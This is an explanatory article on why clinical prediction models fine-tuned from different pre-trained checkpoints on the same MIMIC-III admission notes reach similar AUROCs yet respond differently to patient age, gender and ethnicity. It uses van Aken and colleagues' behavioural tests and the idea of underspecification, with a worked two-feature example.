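# Fine-tuning variance: why clinical models trained on the same data behave differently

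## From a pre-trained language model to a clinical predictor

A clinical prediction model estimates a patient's chance of an outcome such as death in hospital, readmission within 30 days or the failure of a transplanted kidney. Many models work from tables of measurements. Others start from a language model, a neural network trained on text, and so can take a doctor's notes as input. To build one of these, developers usually take a network that someone else has trained on a very large body of general or biomedical text, and train it further on hospital records with known outcomes. The first stage is called pre-training and the second is called fine-tuning.

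Models fine-tuned on the same records can have nearly the same test score and still respond differently to patient details. *What Do You See in this Patient?* (van Aken, Herrmann and Löser, 2021) compared three models whose scores for predicting death were within two percentage points of each other, and only one responded strongly to the patient's stated age. Fine-tuning variance is the spread in scores or behaviour among models fine-tuned on the same data. It arises from differences between the pre-trained networks or from randomness in the fine-tuning.

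### One admission note, step by step

Much of the evidence comes from MIMIC-III, a database of de-identified intensive care records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Massachusetts from 2001 to 2012. The records include diagnoses, procedures, drugs, laboratory values and free-text notes. Researchers with the required credentials can obtain them through the PhysioNet repository after accepting the terms of use. In *Clinical Outcome Prediction from Admission Notes using Self-Supervised Knowledge Integration*, van Aken, Papaioannou and colleagues (2021) used the database to create a prediction task. Public admission notes are scarce, so they took discharge summaries and kept only the sections that a doctor could have written when the patient arrived, such as the chief complaint, medical history and physical examination. This gave them 48,745 notes of about 400 words each. Roughly one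 in ten admissions ended in death.

Such a note might describe a 78-year-old man with diabetes who arrives feverish and confused. A program called a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A common word like "fever" is a single token, while a rare drug name may be split into four or five. Van Aken and colleagues cut off every note at 512 tokens, the most their networks could take, so the end of any longer note never reached the model.

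The tokens then pass into the encoder, the pre-trained part of the model. Many clinical encoders descend from BERT, which Google published in 2018. The smaller version of BERT represents each token as a list of 768 numbers and revises these lists in 12 successive layers. Each layer mixes in information from the other tokens, so the numbers for "confused" come to depend on "78-year-old" and "feverish". The tokenizer also places a marker at the front of every text. After the last layer, the marker's list, h, serves as a summary of the whole note.

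A new output layer turns the summary into a risk. Ravichandran, Osmandoja and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Unified Multimodal Learners for Clinical Prediction*, give the usual form:

ŷ = softmax(Wh + b)

Here W is a grid of weights with one row for each outcome, b is a pair of constants, and softmax rescales the two results into probabilities that add up to 1. Before fine-tuning, an output of 0.18 for death would be meaningless, because the software fills W with random numbers.

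### What pre-training leaves and what fine-tuning changes

Pre-training needs no outcome labels and produces no estimate of who will die. BERT's developers hid words in running text and adjusted the network's weights until it filled the gaps well. Decoders, the family that includes the GPT models, learn to predict the next word instead. The result is a checkpoint, a file of weights that stores regularities of the text only as numbers. These regularities include the association of "metastatic" with "carcinoma" and of certain drugs with certain diseases, as well as the words that tend to surround "elderly" or "homeless".

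Van Aken and colleagues tried to make a checkpoint better suited to that question. They started from BioBERT, a BERT with further training on biomedical articles, and gave it pairs of short passages, one from an admission section and one from a discharge section. In half of the pairs, the passages came from different documents, and they trained the network to distinguish these from pairs taken from the same document. The resulting checkpoint, CORe, had been trained on many pairings of symptoms with outcomes before fine-tuning began.

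Fine-tuning uses the labels. The computer runs a small batch of notes through the network and calculates a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual outcome. For the feverish man with a predicted risk of 0.18, the loss is 0.20 if he survives and 1.71 if he dies. The computer works out how each weight contributed to the loss, shifts it slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and takes the next batch. One complete execution of this procedure is called a run and produces one model.

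Developers can choose how many of the network's weights to train. Full fine-tuning trains all of them, which in the smaller BERT means about 110 million plus the 1,538 in the new output layer. Training only the output layer leaves the encoder frozen, so the predicted risk can depend only on information the checkpoint already encodes in h. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) lies between the two. It freezes an original weight matrix W₀, adds the product of two thin matrices to get W₀ + BA, and trains only B and A. For a 768 by 768 matrix and a rank of 8 (the shorter dimension of B and A), LoRA trains 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824. Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026), in *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events*, used LoRA with rank 32 to adapt gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight decoder with 120 billion parameters, to 6,400 questions about later events in MIMIC-III admissions.

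Freezing the pre-trained weights saves computation but can reduce accuracy. In *ClinicRealm*, a benchmark of 31 models on clinical prediction, Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that the less advanced language models generally did better after fine-tuning than with their pre-trained weights frozen.

### Where two models can diverge

If two teams use identical notes, labels and settings, part of the difference between their models will be due to chance. A computer generates all the "random" draws in a run from a number called the random seed, so the same seed normally gives the same draws.

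| Point of difference | What varies | Does the fine-tuning seed control it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training text | Web pages, biomedical articles or hospital notes | No |
| Tokenizer | Which words stay whole | No |
| Pre-training objective | Filling gaps, predicting the next word, matching admissions to outcomes | No |
| Seed of pre-training | Starting weights and order of the text in the first training | No |
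| Starting weights of new layers | Random numbers in the output layer or the LoRA grids | Yes |
| Data order | Which notes share a batch, and when | Yes |
| Dropout | Which internal values drop to zero at each training step | Yes |
| Hardware arithmetic | Rounding in the last digits | No |

A team that downloads a checkpoint inherits its tokenizer and its pre-training text, objective and seed. The team usually can't know what a second pre-training run would have produced, because most developers publish only one. Exceptions include *The MultiBERTs* (2021), which repeated BERT's pre-training with different seeds, and *PolyPythias* (2025), which extended a family of decoders to ten seeds at each of five sizes.

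Dropout sets a randomly chosen share of the network's internal values, often a tenth, to zero at each training step so that predictions do not depend on just a few of them. Developers switch it off once training ends.

Arithmetic can also make training runs differ, because computers round, and with rounding the order of addition matters. To three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 101. Graphics processors (GPUs) add thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that can change from one run to the next. The effect on a single operation is tiny. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) reports 0.003% in one test. Setting a random seed does not control this variation, though an engineer can often switch it off.

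These discrepancies can grow over many training steps. In *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, Morin and Willetts (2020) fixed the starting weights and data order of image-recognition networks, and GPU arithmetic alone still produced more than 80% of the standard deviation in test loss. That figure comes from image networks and 2020 software, so it can't be assumed to hold for a clinical encoder, but it shows that fixing the seed may not be enough to reproduce a model. The same seed can also produce different random numbers on different machines. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) describes an older GPU whose random numbers differed from those of four other GPUs with the same seed when more than 40,960 were requested at once.

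All of these differences end up in the weights. The randomness people see in chatbots arises later, when the finished model generates text by drawing each token from a set of probabilities, so the same weights can give different answers. Some clinical models work this way. Stanford HAI's *Why 'Zero-Shot' Clinical Predictions Are Risky* (2026) describes systems that simulate, for example, 100 possible futures for a patient and report a 60% risk of readmission if the patient is readmitted in 60 of them. If the true share is 60%, the estimate from a new set of 100 will typically be off by about five percentage points, and the estimate from a larger set will typically be off by less.

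Always choosing the most probable token removes random sampling, but a little variation remains. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that outputs still changed with the GPU type, the number of GPUs and the batch size, and that calculating in 32-bit precision nearly eliminated these changes. Batch size matters because a server may process a request differently depending on which other requests arrive with it, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains.

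A fine-tuned encoder returns the same risk every time it is given the same note, apart from rounding. Repeating the query therefore neither reduces fine-tuning variance nor shows what risk a model fine-tuned with another seed would have given.

### What the scores measure

Researchers hold back some of the records before training and use them to score the model. With MIMIC-III, the held-back notes come from the same hospital and years as the training notes, so this is an in-distribution test. Van Aken and colleagues split their notes by patient, so that no patient appeared in both the training and test sets. They also ran an out-of-distribution test on 1,118 notes from a separate collection with a different structure and writing style.

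The usual score is the AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome above a randomly chosen patient who did not. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Four invented patients are enough to calculate one:

| Patient | Outcome | Predicted risk | Risk after halving |
|---|---|---|---|
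| A | Died | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| B | Survived | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| C | Died | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| D | Survived | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Patients A and C died, and B and D survived, so there are four ways to pair a patient who died with one who survived. The model ranks three of these pairs correctly, putting only C and B in the wrong order, so its AUROC is 0.75. Halving every risk doesn't change the order, so the AUROC stays the same. However, the original risks add up to two expected deaths, the number that occurred, while the halved risks add up to one. If a ward called a doctor for every patient with a risk above 0.5, it would call one for A and B using the original risks, but for nobody using the halved risks.

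Halving the predicted risks spoils calibration, the match between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Of the patients given a 20% risk, about 20% should have the outcome. Expected calibration error, a common summary, groups predictions of similar risk and averages the gap between predicted and observed frequency across the groups. Turtel and colleagues report that their LoRA adapter raised the AUROC from 0.70 to 0.80 and cut the calibration error from 0.127 to 0.040, compared with the same decoder given only written instructions.

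Before that training, the decoder ranked events clearly better than chance, but its probabilities were poor. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), was 0.199. Lower is better, and assigning 24.8% to every question scored 0.200.

On the admission notes, van Aken and colleagues measured an AUROC for predicting death of 0.811 with BERT, 0.826 with BioBERT and 0.840 with CORe, all fine-tuned on the same data. Buyers often have to choose between models based on gaps of one or two hundredths. These scores measure how well each model ranks patients within one hospital's records, but they leave much of the models' other behavior undetermined, a condition known as underspecification.

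### Who uses which kind of model now

*Large Language Models for Health Care Text Classification* (Sakai and Lam, 2026) reviewed 65 studies and found that fine-tuning was the most common approach. Thirty-five studies fine-tuned a model, and 17 relied on prompting, which means giving a model written instructions without further training. The studies end in 2024, and the choice of approach now depends more on the task. Ravichandran and colleagues predicted death in hospital from MIMIC-III notes and measurements, and their fine-tuned encoder reached an AUROC of 0.93, the same as a much larger fine-tuned decoder. On terse ambulance notes, the decoders did better. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on five tasks, including predicting readmission and denied insurance claims. Prompted models were weak on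 every task except predicting mortality. The paper's own one-billion-parameter model, pre-trained partly on hospital records and then fine-tuned, beat fine-tuned general models up to 70 times its size.

Prompting has improved most on notes. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) found that small fine-tuned clinical models performed much better than prompting. Zhu and colleagues report the reverse for predicting deaths from first-day notes, where the prompted DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.908 and the best fine-tuned encoder scored 0.880, though the test set had 200 patients and only 20 deaths. Conventional models kept their lead on structured records when training data were ample.

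Some clinicians already use such conventional models. The German transplant centre in the study by Ravichandran and colleagues uses gradient boosting, a method built from decision trees. The US Department of Veterans Affairs runs its suicide-risk programme on structured records. Levy, Levis and colleagues are testing whether language models applied to clinical notes could improve such predictions (*Comparative Evaluation of Pretrained Large Language Models for Suicide Risk Prediction*, 2026).

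## Three clinical models, the same hospital notes, different behaviour

Van Aken and colleagues compared three clinical models with similar AUROCs in *What Do You See in this Patient?* (preprint 2021, final version 2022). They changed the patient's stated age, gender or ethnicity in thousands of admission notes and recorded how the predictions changed, which AUROC does not measure. They concluded that model behaviour "varies drastically even when fine-tuned on the same data". Their results support this for age and for the general level of predicted risk, but gender and ethnicity had only small effects on predicted mortality.

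The three models were BioBERT, CORe and PubMedBERT. Van Aken and colleagues used the smaller BERT architecture for all three so that they could study the effect of pre-training. They fine-tuned each one twice on admission notes from MIMIC-III, once to predict death in hospital and once to predict the diagnoses at discharge, from 1,266 possible codes. The published paper gives a single set of hyperparameters (settings fixed before training) for all three models: batches of 20 notes, a learning rate of 0.00005, dropout of 0.1, 1,000 warm-up steps, and early stopping, which ends a run once results on a separate set of validation notes stop improving.

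### Three pre-training histories

Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2019) built BioBERT from the weights of BERT, which Google had trained on Wikipedia and a collection of books. They continued the training on abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, and in some versions on full-text articles as well. They kept BERT's vocabulary so that BioBERT would stay compatible with existing BERT models. As a result, its tokenizer splits many medical words into fragments that mean little by themselves. "Immunoglobulin", for example, becomes seven tokens.

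CORe is BioBERT with additional training on pairs of admission and discharge passages. Most of the passages came from clinical notes, including 32,721 MIMIC-III discharge summaries, and the rest from published case reports, Wikipedia articles on diseases and health websites. The MIMIC-III summaries were all from the training set, so van Aken and colleagues did not train CORe on the test notes. Even so, CORe was the only one of the three checkpoints pre-trained on text from the hospital that treated the test patients.

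In *Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing*, Gu, Tinn and colleagues (2020) doubted that a biomedical model gains anything from general text. They trained PubMedBERT from random starting weights on 14 million PubMed abstracts and built its vocabulary from the same abstracts. BERT splits "naloxone", a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, into four tokens, while PubMedBERT keeps it as one. They also changed the gap-filling exercise. BERT's developers hid individual tokens, so the network could often guess a hidden fragment from the rest of the word. Whole-word masking hides every fragment of a chosen word, so the network has to rely on the surrounding sentence.

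| | BioBERT | CORe | PubMedBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | BERT | BioBERT | Random |
| Text added | Biomedical research | Clinical notes, case reports, articles on diseases | Biomedical research |
| Source of vocabulary | Wikipedia and books | Wikipedia and books | PubMed |
| Capital letters | Kept | Kept | Converted to lower case |
| Main exercise | Filling gaps | Matching admissions to outcomes | Filling gaps, whole words hidden |

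The choice of vocabulary also affects how much of a note fits into a model's input. On the biomedical datasets that Gu and colleagues used, the PubMed vocabulary produced 15% to 28% fewer tokens than BERT's for the same text. All three models had the same files, but each could take only 512 tokens at a time, so PubMedBERT probably received a larger part of each long note than BioBERT or CORe did.

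### Rewriting the test notes

The test set contained 9,829 notes. For each group of interest, van Aken and colleagues made a full copy in which every patient belonged to that group. In the female copy, for example, "58yo man" became "58yo woman" and the pronouns changed to match, while notes about women stayed the same. If a note did not mention the characteristic, which was common for ethnicity, the program inserted a mention using wording based on how doctors had described patients in the training notes.

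Age required 73 copies, one for each year from 18 to 89 and one for the label that MIMIC-III substitutes for the exact age of its oldest patients. This produced more than 700,000 predictions per model for each task. The gender groups were female, male and transgender. The ethnicity groups were White, African American, Hispanic and Asian, and another copy mentioned no ethnicity.

Van Aken and colleagues then averaged each model's predictions over each copy. They did not check whether the predictions for altered notes were correct, because nobody knows what would have happened to a 58-year-old man if he had been an 80-year-old woman. They also doubted the recorded outcomes, which show only one of the courses a patient's illness could have taken and may reflect biased treatment. Ignoring the outcomes also let them test groups that hardly occur in the data, such as transgender patients, who were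 described in only seven training notes.

Because every copy contains the same patients, a difference between two averages can come only from the altered words. But changing only those words makes some of the notes implausible. An 18-year-old may have an 85-year-old's medical history, and a model has had no similar examples to learn from.

To express the effect of belonging to one group, van Aken and colleagues subtracted the average for all the other groups:

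cᵢ = pᵢ − (Σⱼ pⱼ) / N, with the sum over every group j except i

Here pᵢ is the mean predicted probability when every note describes a patient in group i, and N is the number of other groups. They used the formula for their charts of diagnoses, but it works equally well on the mean risks of death that van Aken and colleagues report, given here as percentages:

| Description in the note | BioBERT | CORe | PubMedBERT |
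|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 12.1% | 24.5% | 33.3% |
| Female | 11.9% | 23.9% | 33.5% |
| Transgender | 11.7% | 22.9% | 32.6% |
| African American | 11.6% | 23.9% | 32.9% |
| Asian | 11.8% | 23.8% | 33.0% |
| Hispanic | 11.8% | 23.7% | 33.1% |
| White | 11.9% | 23.5% | 32.9% |
| No ethnicity mentioned | 12.0% | 24.3% | 33.3% |

PubMedBERT's mean predicted risk of death is 32.6% when every patient is described as transgender, and averages (33.5 + 33.3) / 2 = 33.4% across the other two gender groups. The difference is c = 32.6 − 33.4 = −0.8 percentage points. The same calculation gives −1.3 for CORe and −0.3 for BioBERT.

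### Similar rankings, different levels of risk

The three models had similar AUROCs on both tasks. For diagnoses, the figure is an average over the separate codes.

| | PubMedBERT | CORe | BioBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, death in hospital | 0.8428 | 0.8404 | 0.8255 |
| AUROC, diagnoses | 0.8375 | 0.8354 | 0.8281 |
| Mean predicted risk of death | about 33% | about 24% | about 12% |

The models' mean predicted risks imply roughly 3,270 deaths among the 9,829 test patients with PubMedBERT, 2,390 with CORe and 1,180 with BioBERT. In the whole dataset, 10.5% of admissions ended in death, which would be about 1,040 deaths in a test set of this size. PubMedBERT had the highest AUROC but overestimated mortality by a factor of about three, while BioBERT had the lowest AUROC and came close to the true rate. A hospital that set the same alarm threshold for all three models would probably get very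 different numbers of alarms.

This is the largest difference in the study, but pre-training may explain little of it. Deaths are rare in the data, and developers sometimes compensate with class balancing, which gives each death more weight in the loss. With full balancing, a model that had learned nothing about individual patients would predict a 50% risk for everyone instead of 10.5%. In the 2021 paper that introduced CORe, van Aken and colleagues used an automatic search to choose the learning rate, dropout and other settings, including whether to use class balancing. The search could have turned balancing on for one model and off for another.

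The two versions of the later study differ on whether it reused those earlier models. In the preprint, van Aken and colleagues write that they took the BioBERT and CORe models from the 2021 paper and fine-tuned only PubMedBERT. In the published version, they write that they fine-tuned all three with the same hyperparameters. The AUROCs for BioBERT and CORe match those in the 2021 paper to the last digit on both tasks, so the models were probably reused. Neither version lists class balancing among its hyperparameters, so the cause of the gap in mean risk is still unknown.

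The gap is also easier to repair than other differences in behaviour. A developer can recalibrate a model by fitting a steadily rising curve from its predicted risks to the observed death rates, which leaves the AUROC unchanged. This recalibration cannot make a model respond to age if it did not already.

### Age

Age had a strong effect on predicted mortality only in CORe. As the stated age rose, CORe's mean prediction followed the death rates in the training data more closely than the other models' did. BioBERT's prediction hardly changed until the label for patients over 90, where it rose. PubMedBERT's rose slightly after 60 and more steeply at the over-90 label.

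BioBERT's curve may look flat partly because its predicted risks are about half of CORe's, so an effect of the same relative size would look half as large on a chart. That can't explain PubMedBERT's weak response, since its predicted risks are the highest of the three. "Drastically" is a fair description of how much the models differ in their response to age. If two patients had identical notes except that one was 40 and the other 80, CORe would typically give the older patient a clearly higher risk, while BioBERT would give them almost the same one.

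BioBERT may still give old and young patients different risks in practice, even though it responds weakly to the stated age. Older patients tend to have longer medical histories and take more medications, and the test leaves those details in the notes unchanged. This may be why BioBERT's AUROC was only 1.5 points below CORe's. The stated age matters most for patients whose notes contain few other signs of their age, such as an 85-year-old with no previous illnesses.

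CORe's stronger response was not always medically sensible either. Its curve reproduced peaks and troughs in the training data that reflected which patients happened to be in the database at particular ages. In the 2021 paper, van Aken and colleagues had already seen such peaks when they varied the age in 20 notes by hand. They also found that CORe did not predict higher mortality for a body temperature above 105°F. Both findings suggest that these models learn associations with particular number tokens but learn little about how numbers are ordered. The diagnosis models showed the same weakness, predicting a higher risk of an irregular heartbeat at age 73 than at 74.

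In other respects, the three diagnosis models responded to age in much the same way. Van Aken and colleagues plotted eight diagnoses as examples. All three models gave higher probabilities of acute kidney failure to older patients and higher probabilities of drug abuse to younger ones, though these trends were weaker than in the training data.

Both BioBERT models, one predicting diagnoses and the other mortality, started from the same checkpoint, and the diagnosis model used age. The checkpoint must therefore have either contained information about age or been able to acquire it quickly during fine-tuning. The mortality model made almost no use of this information, because of either the task or that particular training run. A single yes-or-no label per patient may give the network less to learn from than a list of diagnoses, many of which depend on age. The difference may also be due to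 chance.

### Gender and ethnicity

The effects on predicted mortality were much smaller. The largest gap between gender groups was 1.6 percentage points, between male and transgender patients in CORe. Women and men differed by 0.6 points in CORe and by 0.2 in the other two models. Mentioning an ethnicity lowered the mean risk in all three models by at most 0.8 points.

Mean predictions across the four ethnicities differed by only 0.2 to 0.4 points in each model, and the study gives no margins of error, so rankings of the groups mean little. Van Aken and colleagues report that White and African American patients received the lowest mortality predictions, but this is true only for PubMedBERT, where the two groups are tied. In CORe, White patients had the lowest mean and African American patients had the highest. In BioBERT, the order was reversed.

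Using the whole test set instead of a few notes probably helped keep these estimates modest. In the earlier test on 20 notes, CORe's predicted mortality was 5% higher for men than for women. On all 9,829 notes, it was 24.5% for men and 23.9% for women, a relative difference of 2.5%.

Because the models' usual mortality predictions differ, absolute and relative changes give different comparisons. In absolute terms, the word "transgender" lowered predicted mortality more than twice as much in PubMedBERT as in BioBERT. Relative to each model's usual prediction, the reduction was about 2.5% in both and about 5% in CORe. PubMedBERT's reputation as the model most sensitive to gender and ethnicity is based on its diagnosis predictions.

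The contrast between the models is clearer in their diagnosis predictions. Van Aken and colleagues charted the 24 most common diagnoses, and PubMedBERT's probabilities for most of them fell when a note described the patient as transgender, with exceptions including irregular heartbeat and drug abuse. CORe's and BioBERT's probabilities changed less. Gender's most noticeable effect in BioBERT was a lower probability of urinary tract disorders in men, which is medically reasonable. Ethnicity produced a similar contrast. In PubMedBERT, mentioning African American ethnicity raised the probabilities of high blood pressure and drug abuse, and mentioning Hispanic ethnicity raised that of anaemia. The predicted probability of chronic kidney disease rose when the note mentioned no ethnicity.

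These patterns resemble those in the training data but are weaker. For gender, the differences between groups were about ten times as large in the training data as in the models' predictions. So if a diagnosis was ten percentage points less common in one group, a model might predict a probability about one point lower when the note named that group. Such a shift would seldom matter for a single patient, but across a hospital it could change who receives a test if doctors order the test whenever the probability passes a fixed limit.

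The published paper by van Aken and colleagues is inconsistent about which models showed one of its most serious findings. In the results section, they write that mentioning African American ethnicity lowered the probabilities of many diagnoses in CORe and, less markedly, in BioBERT. They warn that doctors using these models might order fewer tests for African American patients. In the discussion, they list lower diagnosis risks for African American patients among the sensitivities of PubMedBERT. The results section is more reliable because it describes the charts model by model. The sentence in the discussion is also absent from the preprint, so it may be a slip made during revision. It would be safer to test a particular model before citing the finding against it.

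CORe and BioBERT may also have learned diagnoses from different labels. The 2021 paper introduced ICD+, which trains a model to predict the main diagnosis codes along with more detailed codes and the words in their descriptions. The later study's AUROC for CORe, 0.8354, is the one van Aken and colleagues obtained with ICD+, but its AUROC for BioBERT, 0.8281, is the one they obtained without it. BioBERT scored 0.8317 with ICD+, which halves the gap. If the later study reused these models, its comparison of diagnoses did not hold the fine-tuning data fully constant.

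These figures are averages, which can hide larger changes for individual patients. A mean shift of half a point could come from a half-point change in everyone's risk, or from a five-point rise for half the patients and a four-point fall for the other half. The study does not report how much the individual changes varied.

The test also does not show which behaviour is best. A word that appears in only seven training notes may still be very important, for example if it names a rare disease. Van Aken and colleagues acknowledge that a higher predicted risk may help a group by prompting further medical tests, or harm it by leading doctors to overlook another illness. They recommend that medical professionals decide which characteristics should count as risk factors, and that developers publish their models together with the results of behavioural tests like this one. BHT Berlin, the team's university,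 describes the findings more mildly than the paper does, saying that some of the learned patterns are medically plausible and others are not.

### Pre-training or chance

Van Aken and colleagues attribute the differences in behaviour to pre-training because the models "only differ in their pre-training". Their experiment can't establish this, since they report one result for each model and task and mention no repeated runs. One BioBERT model might have responded to age while another, fine-tuned with a different seed, did not. Without a second run, we can't tell whether BioBERT's flat curve comes from the pre-trained checkpoint or from that one fine-tuning run.

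Repeating runs was already established practice. Gu and colleagues averaged their benchmark scores over five runs per task, and over ten for the three smallest datasets, because they knew results varied with the seed. The mortality task has far more training notes than those small datasets, so its AUROC is probably steadier. The response to age could still vary between runs, since the three models responded differently despite having similar AUROCs. Separating the effect of the checkpoint from that of the seed would take several fine-tuning runs from each checkpoint.

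Even if repeated runs confirmed that the checkpoints were responsible, the study could not show which feature of the pre-training mattered. PubMedBERT differs from BioBERT in its starting weights, vocabulary, treatment of capital letters and masking method, and partly in its pre-training text. Gu and colleagues dealt with this problem by changing one feature at a time. With the PubMed vocabulary fixed, whole-word masking raised their overall benchmark score from 79.62 to 81.16. But they measured only accuracy, not how the models responded to patient characteristics.

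CORe and BioBERT are easier to compare because they share a tokenizer and CORe began as BioBERT. CORe may respond to age because its extra training paired descriptions of newly admitted patients, often including their ages, with accounts of what happened to them. In 2021, van Aken and colleagues also trained one version of CORe on clinical notes alone and another on articles alone, and the two had almost identical AUROCs for mortality (0.8360 and 0.8364). The 2022 study tested only the version trained on both. If it had also tested the other two, and only the version trained on notes had responded strongly to age, that would have suggested that the hospital text was the cause.

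### Reuse of the test

Nobody appears to have fine-tuned the three models again, repeated the test and published the results. The code is public, so a hospital with suitable notes could use it to test its own model. Van Aken's *Behavioral Testing of Clinical NLP Models* provides a script that takes a test set and a fine-tuned model, rewrites the notes and saves the predictions. It handles mortality and diagnoses, and can also vary the patient's weight or combine gender with ethnicity. Models without a BERT-type architecture need a short piece of extra code.

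The closest later work, *DeVisE* (Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues, 2025), used different data and a different kind of model. It prepared 1,001 admission notes in the same way from MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III, and altered vital signs as well as age, gender and ethnicity. It also found that standard scores hid substantial differences in behaviour. Its eight language models were given only instructions, without fine-tuning, so the study does not measure how much two fine-tuning runs from the same checkpoint would diverge.

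## Why equal test scores leave behaviour undetermined

CORe and BioBERT ranked the MIMIC-III test patients almost equally well, but only CORe predicted a clearly higher risk of death for patients described as older. Similar test scores allow this difference because quite different rules can give nearly the same answers for the same patients. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues studied the problem across several fields of machine learning in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2022, first released in 2020). They treat it as a property of the pipeline, the full procedure that trains a model and checks it on held-out data.

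A pipeline searches a set F of possible predictors for one with a low expected loss on the training distribution P, the source from which the training cases come:

R(f) = E[loss(f(x), y)], with cases (x, y) drawn from P

Let F* be the set of predictors in F whose expected loss is close to the lowest achievable. The pipeline is underspecified if F* contains many different predictors. The pipeline returns one of them, and an in-distribution test can't show whether it is the one the developers wanted, because the test only estimates R(f). The choice is arbitrary in that it depends on details such as the random seed rather than on any requirement the developers set. This does no harm if all the predictors in F* would make the same predictions for future patients, but it matters when their predictions match on cases from P and differ on others.

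### When every run has the same fault

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure, in which the training data reward a wrong cue. For example, dermatologists sometimes mark a suspicious mole with ink before photographing it. If the cancerous moles in a dataset carry ink more often than the harmless ones, a network that uses the ink will score better than one that ignores it. Every well-trained run will then use the ink, so developers would have to change the data or the training objective, because retraining with new seeds would produce the same defect. With underspecification, F* may already contain a sound predictor, and some runs may find it.

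Comparing runs can therefore expose underspecification, but it can miss a structural failure. Both problems can occur on the same task. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained medical-imaging networks in groups of 50 that differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. The networks in a group disagreed about some images and all made the same mistake on others.

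### A model with two features

Suppose a model predicts death in hospital from two yes-or-no features of an admission note. The first, x₁, is 1 if the patient is over 80, and the second, x₂, is 1 if the patient takes many regular medications. In this invented hospital the two always agree. Patients with both features died, and patients with neither survived. The model is:

ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The model predicts 0 for patients with neither feature and w₁ + w₂ for patients with both, so any weights that sum to 1 fit the data perfectly, including (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, −2). The held-out patients come from the same hospital, so the features agree for them too, and all of these models get a perfect test score.

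Training has to end at one of them. Take squared error as the loss, and let p be the share of patients who have both features:

L = ½p(w₁ + w₂ − 1)²

∂L/∂w₁ = ∂L/∂w₂ = p(w₁ + w₂ − 1)

Fine-tuning adjusts the weights by gradient descent, which changes each weight in proportion to its slope. A run that starts at (1, 0) or (0, 1) stays there, because the weights already sum to 1 and both slopes are zero. From any other starting point, the two slopes are equal, so both weights change by the same amount and the difference between them stays constant. For example, a run that starts at (0.3, −0.1) ends at (0.7, 0.3).

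Starting both weights at zero removes this dependence on the starting point, but the result still depends on how large each feature is when it reaches the model. Suppose the model receives 2x₁ in place of x₁ and learns weights v₁ and v₂:

ŷ = v₁(2x₁) + v₂x₂

Doubling x₁ doubles the slope for v₁, so v₁ grows twice as fast as v₂. Training ends when 2v₁ + v₂ = 1, which happens at v₁ = 0.4 and v₂ = 0.2. The effective weight on x₁ is then 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, and the weight on x₂ is 0.2. The scale affects both the speed of learning and the prediction, so a 2-to-1 difference in scale becomes a 4-to-1 difference in influence. If the second feature is doubled instead, the effective weights are 0.2 and 0.8.

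This result follows from a general rule that D'Amour and colleagues use. Gradient descent from zero finds the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. Here that sum is 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.20. Relying only on the doubled feature would need weights of 0.5 and 0, whose squares sum to 0.25, and relying only on the other would need weights of 0 and 1, whose squares sum to 1.

| Starting weights | Scale of x₁ and x₂ | Effective weights | Held-out test | Prediction for x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 |
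|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | Perfect | 1.0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 | Perfect | 0.0 |
| (0.3, −0.1) | 1 and 1 | 0.7 and 0.3 | Perfect | 0.7 |
| (0, 0) | 2 and 1 | 0.8 and 0.2 | Perfect | 0.8 |
| (0, 0) | 1 and 2 | 0.2 and 0.8 | Perfect | 0.2 |

The last column is for an 85-year-old who takes no medication. The two models that started from zero give this patient risks of 80% and 20%. Neither the training set nor the test set included anyone like this, so the scores did not affect which answer the hospital would get.

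### Starting weights and feature strength in real models

In a clinical encoder, nearly all the starting weights come from the checkpoint, and the random seed determines only those of the new output layer. Data order and dropout can still make two runs diverge when they start with similar weights.

The scale of a feature corresponds to how much the checkpoint's summary of the note, h, changes when the feature changes. If replacing "40-year-old" with "85-year-old" changes h a lot in one checkpoint and only slightly in another, the first will learn to use age more easily during fine-tuning. This may be why CORe responded more strongly to age, though van Aken and colleagues did not measure how much age changes h.

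Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, call this property availability and distinguish it from predictivity, which is how reliably a feature indicates the label. They built artificial datasets with two features, the more predictive of which classified 90% of cases correctly by itself. In one test the weaker feature classified 85% correctly, but they made it 64 times as large. Neural networks relied on the weaker feature more than the best possible classifier would have, and deeper networks did so more. Availability and predictivity can also be hard to separate, since *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut became more available as its correlation with the true label rose.

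Hermann and colleagues found little such bias in linear models. This does not contradict the two-feature example, which also uses a linear model. Their features sometimes predicted different labels, so one set of weights fitted the data best. In the example, the two features always predict the same label, so no single set of weights fits best.

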